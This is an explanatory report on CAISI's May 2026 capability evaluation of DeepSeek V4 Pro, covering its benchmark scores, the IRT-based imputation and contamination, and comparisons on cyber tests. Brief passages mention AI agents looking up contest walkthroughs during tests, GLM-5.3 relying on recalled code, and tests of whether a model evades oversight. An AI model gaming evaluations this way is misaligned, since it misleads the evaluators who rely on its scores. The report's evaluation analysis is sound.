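# How DeepSeek V4 Pro scored in each domain of CAISI's May 2026 evaluation

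## What CAISI tested and how to read the scores

On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks cover five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. V4 Pro came within 3 percentage points of the best American model on every mathematics test, but was more than 30 points behind in cybersecurity, in abstract reasoning and on one of the two software engineering tests.

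CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The announcement accompanied CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which covered three older models. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American dominance in AI, which suggests that CAISI has some interest in the outcome. However, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by their results, and seven of the nine are public, so outsiders can rerun them. CAISI is also experienced. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, some of them on unreleased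 models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### The four models

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

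OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has the highest or joint-highest score on all nine benchmarks, so "the best US model" always means GPT-5.5 here. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model, which CAISI also used as its reference for prices.

All four models can reason in text before they answer, and their developers let users set how much. CAISI ran V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at "max" and the two OpenAI models at "xhigh". In DeepSeek-AI's own tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 72.9% without reasoning, 89.1% at "high" and 90.1% at "max". CAISI's scores therefore show V4 Pro at full effort, and it would probably score lower at a lower setting.

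DeepSeek has also used the name V4 Pro for more than one model. CAISI tested the April 2026 version, which DeepSeek-AI described as a preview. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced the general release, with what it called major upgrades for agents, and kept the model name. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a page in NVIDIA's model catalogue, this release supersedes the preview.

A month later DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, a smaller model with 552 billion parameters, and reported that it outperformed V4 Pro. DeepSeek also said that from 14 September its servers would answer requests for V4 Pro with V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. After that date, requests for V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own service therefore went to a different model from the one CAISI tested. Using the tested model requires the April weights, which were still available for download in August, as Willison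 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*.

CAISI appears to have published no test of the August version or of V4.1-Flash by early December 2026. Its latest published work on a Chinese model seems to be the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from 23 July, which covers only the cybersecurity of another company's model. Other groups have tested the newer DeepSeek models for safety. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, of whether an October update of V4.1-Flash would exceed its instructions or evade human oversight. Fangcun's results aren't comparable with CAISI's percentages.

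The later versions may well do better than the preview, especially in agentic tests, where a model uses tools to work through many steps. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) gives the August version a score of 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. DeepSeek-AI had reported 67.9 for the April preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If both figures refer to the same edition of the test, CAISI's agentic scores are the most likely to be out of date.

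### Nine benchmarks in five domains

The cybersecurity benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. The two software benchmarks are SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported bugs in real open-source projects, and PortBench, in which it rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain expert-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The only abstract reasoning benchmark is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of picture puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The mathematics benchmarks, OTIS-AIME-2025, PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025, use problems from competitions for strong high-school students.

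CAISI reported its May results as whole percentages. In July, the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave decimals and standard errors for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The July figures all round to the May ones, which suggests that both sets come from the same runs. The table shows the May percentages, with the July figures in brackets.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | GPT-5.4 mini (xhigh) | Opus 4.6 (max) | V4 Pro (max) |
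|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% (70.5 ± 2.7) | 32% | 46% | 32%, imputed |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% (81.0 ± 1.8) | 73% | 79% | 74% (73.6 ± 2.8) |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% (78.0 ± 2.6) | 41% | 60% | 44% (43.8 ± 5.4) |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% (79.0 ± 2.9) | 74% | 72% | 74% (73.5 ± 3.1) |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% (95.5 ± 1.5) | 87% | 91% | 90% (90.4 ± 2.1) |
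| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | no score | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% (100.0 ± 0.0) | 90% | 92% | 97% (97.1 ± 1.2) |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% (96.4 ± 1.3) | 93% | 95% | 96% (96.4 ± 1.3) |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% (98.7 ± 0.7) | 92% | 94% | 96% (95.7 ± 1.3) |
| All five | Overall capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

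V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is imputed, meaning CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the full score with a statistical model. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI mentions technical problems with that run. The July appendix leaves out ARC-AGI-2, so the scores in that row have no decimals.

The percentages measure different things on different benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the score is the share of questions the model answered correctly. On PortBench, it is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so a program that half works earns partial credit. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI took the unweighted average across tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, combines results differently, so its official scores are not directly comparable with CAISI's.

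### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud-based servers, which had Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, rather than through DeepSeek's service. CAISI explained in July that it downloads the weights of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, while it reaches the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for V4 Pro's settings: how much text the model can work with at once, how long its answers can be, how random its word choices are, which standing instructions it receives, and whether it keeps its earlier reasoning from one step to the next.

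A model of this size is easy to misconfigure, and a bad setting can lower its scores without any visible failure. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, scoring 90.4% against the reported 90.1%. The difference is far smaller than the standard error of 2.1 points, which is good evidence that the weights and basic settings were correct. It is weaker evidence for the agentic tests, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and would not reveal a fault in how the model calls tools.

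According to the July report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and measure the most the model can do. OpenAI puts these safeguards around the model to stop dangerous requests. The public version has them on and might score lower on hacking tasks.

Three of the nine benchmarks are agentic tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench. A language model only produces text, so in these tests it needs a program to carry out its commands. CAISI used the ReAct ("reasoning and acting") agent from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit of the UK's AI Security Institute. The model writes down its reasoning and a command, and the program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and decides what to do next. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

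CAISI used the same agent for all models, so differences in the surrounding software cannot explain differences in the scores. But a model may work better in the software its developer built for it. DeepSeek-AI tested V4 Pro on coding tasks in its own framework, with up to 500 steps per task.

CAISI expressed the budget in weighted tokens, a measure of how much text the model reads and writes during a task. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The July report gives the weights:

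weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Output is what the model writes, and input is what it reads. The model rereads the earlier conversation at every step of the loop, so input is counted in two ways. Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different tokens, or 20 million including rereading. The output counts in full, the unique input adds 115,000 and the total input adds 400,000, which makes 715,000 weighted tokens. On PortBench the model would still have more than a quarter of its budget left, but on SWE-Bench Verified it would have hit the limit earlier.

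More than half of the 715,000 comes from rereading, even though rereading is weighted at only 2%. Long tasks with many steps therefore use a lot of the budget, and a model that needs many attempts to get a command right uses more of it with each attempt. The scores on the three agentic tests show how much each model solved within that budget. Some models might solve more tasks with a larger budget, but CAISI's table does not show which.

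### What a percentage can hide

A high score on a public benchmark can come partly from memory. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include test tasks or their solutions. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks unaided and saw the answers to 10 of the others during training. If it remembers those answers, it will score 70%, and readers can't tell from the score alone that 10 of those points came from memory.

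The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, whose owner does not publish the tasks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops benchmarks with CAISI, argued for such tests in comments to FedScoop, saying that models "overfit" to widely circulated ones. CAISI describes two of its nine benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated: PortBench, which it built itself, and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 set is a little less protected, because "semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks.

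A benchmark can also be saturated, meaning its problems are so easy that good models all score about the same. On PUMaC 2024, all four models scored between 93% and 96%. The scores alone don't show whether the models are about equally good at mathematics or the problems are too easy to reveal a difference.

Near the top of the scale, percentage points are a poor guide to how much better one model is than another. Statisticians often use odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds three times for every failure, or 75% of the time, has odds of 3. Tripling a model's odds raises its score from 50% to 75%, but from 90% to only about 96%.

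Scores also depend on chance, because a benchmark is a sample of the tasks someone could have set, and a slightly different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If each task is marked right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For GPT-5.5 on the 285 hacking challenges, p = 0.705 gives a standard error of 2.7 points, the same figure CAISI printed. As a rule of thumb, the true score lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so V4 Pro's 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 33% to 55%.

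The error on the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on PortBench, that is about 6 points. The measured gap is 34 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Two standard errors in the table look odd. GPT-5.5 has ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME-2025 because the formula gives zero whenever every answer is right, but the model might still miss a similar problem. V4 Pro has ± 2.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, while the formula gives 2.0 for the 489 problems CAISI lists. An error of 2.8 would fit a run on about 250 problems, though CAISI does not say that it ran fewer. The standard error covers only chance, so contamination, a wrong setting or a tight budget can shift a score without widening the error bar.

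### The overall capability score

The last row of the table condenses each model's results into one number, which CAISI labels "IRT-Estimated Elo". IRT stands for item response theory, a method from the statistics of school exams. When students answer different sets of questions, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. The core of it is one formula:

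p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the capability of the model, δ (delta) is the difficulty of the task and p is the chance that the model solves it. The function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a probability. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, rises towards 100% as the model gets stronger and falls towards zero as the task gets harder. CAISI fits the values of θ and δ that best match the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including the nine in the table. It gives each of the five domains the same weight, so the three mathematics benchmarks together count as much as abstract reasoning.

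A given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, and CAISI chose its scale so that a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds. In July it described the same scale as multiplying the odds by ten for every 400 points, as in chess ratings.

The four scores are 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. By the formula, V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 800, compared with about 43% for GPT-5.4 mini, 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. The ± figures in this row are 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly twice as wide as standard errors, so the ± 28 on V4 Pro's score is not directly comparable to the errors further up the table.

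The formula gives each model a single value of θ, so it cannot represent a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Under the formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. In CAISI's results, the gap varied by subject. Both models scored 96.4% on the math benchmark PUMaC 2024, but on the cybersecurity benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro scored 32%.

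## Cybersecurity: solving hacking challenges

CAISI measured cybersecurity with one benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 challenges from past hacking competitions. V4 Pro scored 32%, which is an estimate because it did not attempt every challenge. GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

### What a capture-the-flag challenge is

CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking competition. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a file, program or server that has a deliberate weakness. Players look for the weakness, use it to get the flag and submit the flag as proof. Most competitions last 24 to 48 hours, and the challenges usually disappear afterwards, according to *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani et al., 2026).

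Gupta and colleagues built an archive at Arizona State University to keep old challenges playable. For each challenge, they reconstruct the original software, package it so that it runs the same on any machine, and write down how they did it. Users open the challenge in a web browser and get a command line with the tools they need. The archive is part of the university's platform for teaching computer security, pwn.college, which CAISI calls "pwn.challenge" on its May page. pwn.college's *CTF Archive* lists contests from 2011 to 2026, ranging from high-school events to a qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the best-known hacking competitions.

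Gupta and colleagues counted 700 challenges. The largest group, with 261, is cryptography, where the player has to recover a badly encrypted message. In the 168 "binary exploitation" challenges, the player has to use a bug in a supplied program to extract a secret from it. In the 125 reverse engineering challenges, the player works out what a program does without seeing its source code. Another 43 are forensics challenges, which involve searching files or recorded data for evidence, and only 26 are about websites. Cryptography, binary exploitation and reverse engineering make up almost four-fifths of the archive, so it mostly tests close reasoning about code and mathematics.

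CAISI picked 285 challenges that it considered difficult. It has not explained how it judged difficulty or how many challenges of each kind it kept, so the mix may differ from the full archive's.

The score is the percentage of challenges that a model completes within its token budget. A model that finds the weakness but runs out of budget before it gets the flag receives no credit, the same as a model that never understood the challenge. Two models with the same score may therefore differ widely in how many other challenges they nearly solved.

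### How the models compare

In July, CAISI published scores on the same benchmark for three more models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table combines these scores with the May results. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of challenges.

| Model | Score | Challenges solved, out of 285 |
|---|---|---|
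| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 201 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 187 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | about 131 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 112 |
| V4 Pro | 32%, imputed | about 91, estimated |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | about 91 |

GPT-5.5 solved about 110 more challenges than CAISI estimated for V4 Pro. Much of this gap exists because GPT-5.5 is unusually good at these tasks. Opus 4.8, a later version of Opus 4.6, scored only about 2 points higher than Opus 4.6 and 22 points lower than GPT-5.5. Without GPT-5.5 in CAISI's May comparison, V4 Pro would have trailed the best remaining American model by 14 points instead of 39.

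GPT-5.5 also did well in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its average pass rate on expert-level tasks as 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. AISI and CAISI use different tasks, so the match with CAISI's 71% is a coincidence. But both organisations found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly and well ahead of the other models, so GPT-5.5's lead is unlikely to be a quirk of CAISI's benchmark.

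DeepSeek's models were already far behind in cybersecurity before V4 Pro. In results that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0% on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software, V3.1 scored 36.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. Those gaps of about 34 and 29 points are similar to the 39-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, but the comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fallen further behind, because CAISI used different benchmarks.

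### How CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score

A footnote to CAISI's table describes V4 Pro's 32% as "imputed from a subset of samples via IRT". IRT is item response theory, the method CAISI used for the overall capability score.

CAISI has not published the details, but an estimate of this kind normally uses other models' results to work out how difficult each challenge is, and V4 Pro's results on the tasks it attempted to work out how capable it is. From these two numbers, the IRT formula gives V4 Pro's chance of solving each challenge it did not attempt. Adding those chances to the number of challenges it solved gives the estimated total.

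As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model attempts 60 of the 285 challenges and solves 24, or 40%. The other 225 are harder on average, and the formula gives the model an average chance of 30% on them, which adds 0.30 × 225 = 67.5 expected solves. The total is 24 + 67.5 = 91.5, or 32% of the 285 challenges.

In this example, almost three-quarters of the challenges counted as solved are only predicted to be solved. Such predictions can be accurate if the formula describes the model well. They can also be better than reporting the 40%, which would be too high because the model attempted the easier challenges.

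The weak point of the hacking prediction is its use of a single capability level. If CAISI estimated that level from all five domains, the prediction depends partly on how well the model does mathematics and science.

Suppose the invented model is 200 points worse at hacking than its general level on CAISI's scale. Its odds of solving each of the remaining 225 challenges would then be about a third of what the formula predicts. If those challenges are all equally hard, its real chance on each is 12.5% instead of 30%, so it would solve about 28 of them, bringing its true score to 52 out of 285, or 18%. If the model is instead 200 points better at hacking, its real chance on each is about 56% and its true score is 53%. The published estimate would be 32% in both cases.

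This is a reasonable worry because V4 Pro's results vary between subjects. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but 16 points lower on PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites whole programs.

V4 Pro's overall capability score of 800 is about a fifth of the way from GPT-5.4 mini's 749 to Opus 4.6's 999. If hacking ability followed overall capability, V4 Pro's hacking score should be about a fifth of the way from GPT-5.4 mini's 32% to Opus 4.6's 46%, or about 35%. CAISI's 32% for V4 Pro is roughly what this comparison predicts, which could mean V4 Pro is about as good at hacking as its overall score suggests. But an estimate that relied mostly on the overall score would also come out near 35%, whatever V4 Pro's real hacking ability.

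CAISI could settle the question by disclosing how many challenges V4 Pro attempted, how it chose them and why it did not run the rest, none of which it has said. If it chose them at random, the share that V4 Pro solved would be a fair, though less precise, measure of its ability without any formula. If the missing challenges were ones where the software crashed or the runs took too long, they may be harder than the others in ways the formula does not account for.

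CAISI has also not said whether the capability level behind the estimate came from all five domains or from cybersecurity alone. In May, it described only a single model covering all the domains and promised a fuller account of the method. In July, it fitted a separate model for its chart of cyber capabilities but did not say whether the 32% came from that model. A capability level based only on cyber tasks would avoid most of the problem, although an AI model could still be good at cryptography and poor at reverse engineering.

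The July report repeats V4 Pro's score as 32, with no decimals and no standard error, while the other four models in that table have both. If V4 Pro had attempted all 285 challenges, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 2.8 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since CAISI has fewer results and the predictions can be wrong.

Even so, only a very large error would change the main result. If the standard error were three times as big, at a little over 8 points, GPT-5.5's 39-point lead would still be more than four times the error on the difference. Opus 4.6's 14-point lead would be only about 1.6 times that error, which chance could explain. It is safe to conclude that V4 Pro was well behind GPT-5.5 and fairly likely that it was behind Opus 4.6, but impossible to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

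### The benchmark is public

Some press reports on the evaluation wrongly described CTF-Archive-Diamond as a private benchmark. It is not one of the two benchmarks that CAISI named as held-out in May, and CAISI's July report calls CTF-Archive "public". Anyone can download the archive's challenge files from GitHub.

The confusion may come from a chart on CAISI's May page. It groups CTF-Archive-Diamond with PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's own results would suggest. DeepSeek left all three out of its technical report, although one of them is public.

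Because the challenges are public, models may have seen some of them in training. Players often post their solutions after a contest, and CAISI has caught AI agents looking up such walkthroughs during tests on another set of challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 challenges from the archive into a training environment. They collected 486 successful attempts from two existing models, one of them DeepSeek's older V3-0324, and trained smaller models on these attempts. This raised the smaller models' scores on three other sets of capture-the-flag challenges by up to 11.6 percentage points.

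Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much a published solution helps a model. They found at least one solution for 150 of the 658 challenges. When they removed the flags from these solutions and gave the rest to the models as hints, success rates rose by as much as 64% in relative terms. A model that remembered a solution from its training might get a similar advantage.

Remembering the flag itself would help only on challenges that keep the flag from the original contest and check each answer against a stored fingerprint of it. Other challenges in the archive create a new flag each time they start. CAISI has not said which method its version uses.

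More recent evidence suggests that models can rely heavily on memory in cyber tests. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on finding weaknesses that researchers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model recalled contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what the model had already found. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

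Contamination normally raises scores, so it is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's low score, but it could still distort the comparison. The 39-point gap would overstate the difference in skill if GPT-5.5's training data contained more of the solutions than V4 Pro's, and understate it if the reverse were true. Outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full training data. Tests on other tasks are the best available way to find out whether V4 Pro is really behind.

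### AISI's tests of V4 Pro

AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 against closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

The first test used 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering, cryptography or finding weaknesses in websites. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for those with one to three years in security, 19 for three to ten years and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates. V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five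 months earlier.

This fits CAISI's results reasonably well. Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, beat V4 Pro by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and both organisations rated GLM-5.2 above V4 Pro. But AISI's narrow tasks are easier on the whole, since only 8 of the 70 require expert experience, while CAISI chose its challenges for their difficulty. V4 Pro could match Opus 4.5 on average and still do worse on the hardest tasks. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts at all four levels, but does not say this about V4 Pro.

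The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed. V4 Pro averaged fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest closed models in cybersecurity. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other simulated networks.

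V4 Pro therefore did relatively worse on the long task than on the short ones. It may lack the knowledge for a particular step, or it may lose track of a plan over hundreds of actions. AISI warns that the results can't distinguish between these explanations. AISI also treats the network tests as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer network tests.

AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do. V4 Pro also occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got it to comply by trying again a few times. CAISI has not reported whether V4 Pro refused any challenges on CTF-Archive-Diamond. According to the July report, CAISI did not remove any model's refusal training, so refusals may have lowered V4 Pro's score by a few points, though AISI's experience suggests that the effect was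 small.

A different token budget could also change the scores. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the hacking tasks models can handle by how long a person would need to complete them. When the researchers raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the figure for GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. AISI checked whether the budget affects its own comparison by running its full set of 96 narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. A larger budget would probably have raised the scores in CAISI's test too, but AISI's check gives no reason to think V4 Pro would have moved up the ranking.

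A five-month lag is compatible with a gap of 39 percentage points because closed models improved very quickly in early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month as V4 Pro, and AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. AISI matched V4 Pro with a model from November 2025, before those jumps, while CAISI compared it with GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jumps.

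### Open-weight models since V4 Pro

V4 Pro may have been the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at first, but not for long. By July, UK AISI considered GLM-5.2, released in June, the best open-weight model it had tested. Later that month, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did better still in a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in 6 and 7 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch.

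The joint assessment found a clearer difference on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading models reached the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not reach it for any. CAISI has published no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro, and V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is not comparable with Kimi K3's 32% here.

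The simulated network in The Last Ones contains a deliberate route for the attack, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing it does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular later tested the released weights on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, which Help Net Security describes as the best result Irregular had recorded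 for an open-weight model. This result is less impressive than the CyberGym score, probably because finding a known weakness is only one part of a complete attack.

The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index. On 16 October 2026, its *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus Research had estimated a lag of about 5.7 months in April, and AISI had estimated 4 to 7 months in July. The three groups used different tasks and methods, so the small differences between their estimates do not show that the gap is growing. All three estimates are for the strongest open-weight models at the time, and V4 Pro had fallen behind the strongest models by October.

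Open-weight models that lag by several months can still do real damage. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

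## Software development: fixing known bugs and rewriting whole programs

On CAISI's two software benchmarks, V4 Pro did much better at fixing known bugs than at rewriting whole programs. It scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and 44% on PortBench, which tests program rewriting. It was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first and 34 points behind on the second.

### Fixing a reported bug

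Each problem in SWE-Bench Verified is a resolved report from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 because many problems in the original 2023 collection were vague or had unfair tests. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). CAISI's version has 489. Nearly half of the 500 (231, by Willison's count) concern the website toolkit Django. The mathematics library SymPy comes next with 75.

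In one Django problem, the software needlessly searches its database when a program asks it to log someone in without giving a username. The model receives a report of this fault and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It has to find the responsible function, change it and submit the result. The human programmer fixed the fault with two lines that made the function stop immediately if the username or password was missing.

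To solve the problem, the model must then pass every test in two groups, which it never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code, and they catch fixes that break something else.

CAISI's July report describes the score differently, as the percentage of relevant test cases that the changed code passed. That would give partial credit, but the published standard errors suggest that CAISI used the usual all-or-nothing rule, since partial credit would normally produce smaller errors. For GPT-5.5's 81.0% on 489 problems, the all-or-nothing formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, the same as CAISI published. The formula also reproduces the published errors for the three other models that CAISI tested in July.

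GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 7.4 points before rounding, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 is probably better at these problems, but the evidence is much weaker than for the hacking challenges. Opus 4.6's lead of about 5 points could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73%, practically the same as V4 Pro.

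### Why DeepSeek reported a higher score

DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, 7 points more than CAISI measured. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the standing instructions, the agent and the token budget.

The budget is the easiest difference to check. DeepSeek's agent allowed up to 500 steps and a conversation of up to 512,000 tokens. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens, and at every step it counted 2% of the conversation's length toward that limit for rereading. A run of 500 steps with a conversation averaging 50,000 tokens would use the whole budget on rereading, leaving nothing for the model's output. Most repairs are probably much shorter, but a model that tries many things before it finds the fault could run out of tokens under CAISI's rules and still succeed under DeepSeek's. CAISI has not said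 how often this happened.

The agent also affects the score. Opus 4.6's score varies by about 5 points between evaluators: DeepSeek lists 80.8%, CAISI measured 79%, and Willison reports 75.6% from a comparison in which every model used the same agent.

CAISI's setup seems to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's, which was only about 2 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table. Part of the difference may be chance, and DeepSeek had an incentive to test its own model under favorable conditions. Reasoning may also have been inactive in CAISI's run. CAISI set the model to "max" but got 73.6%, the same as DeepSeek's score with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek got 79.4% at "high" and 80.6% at "max".

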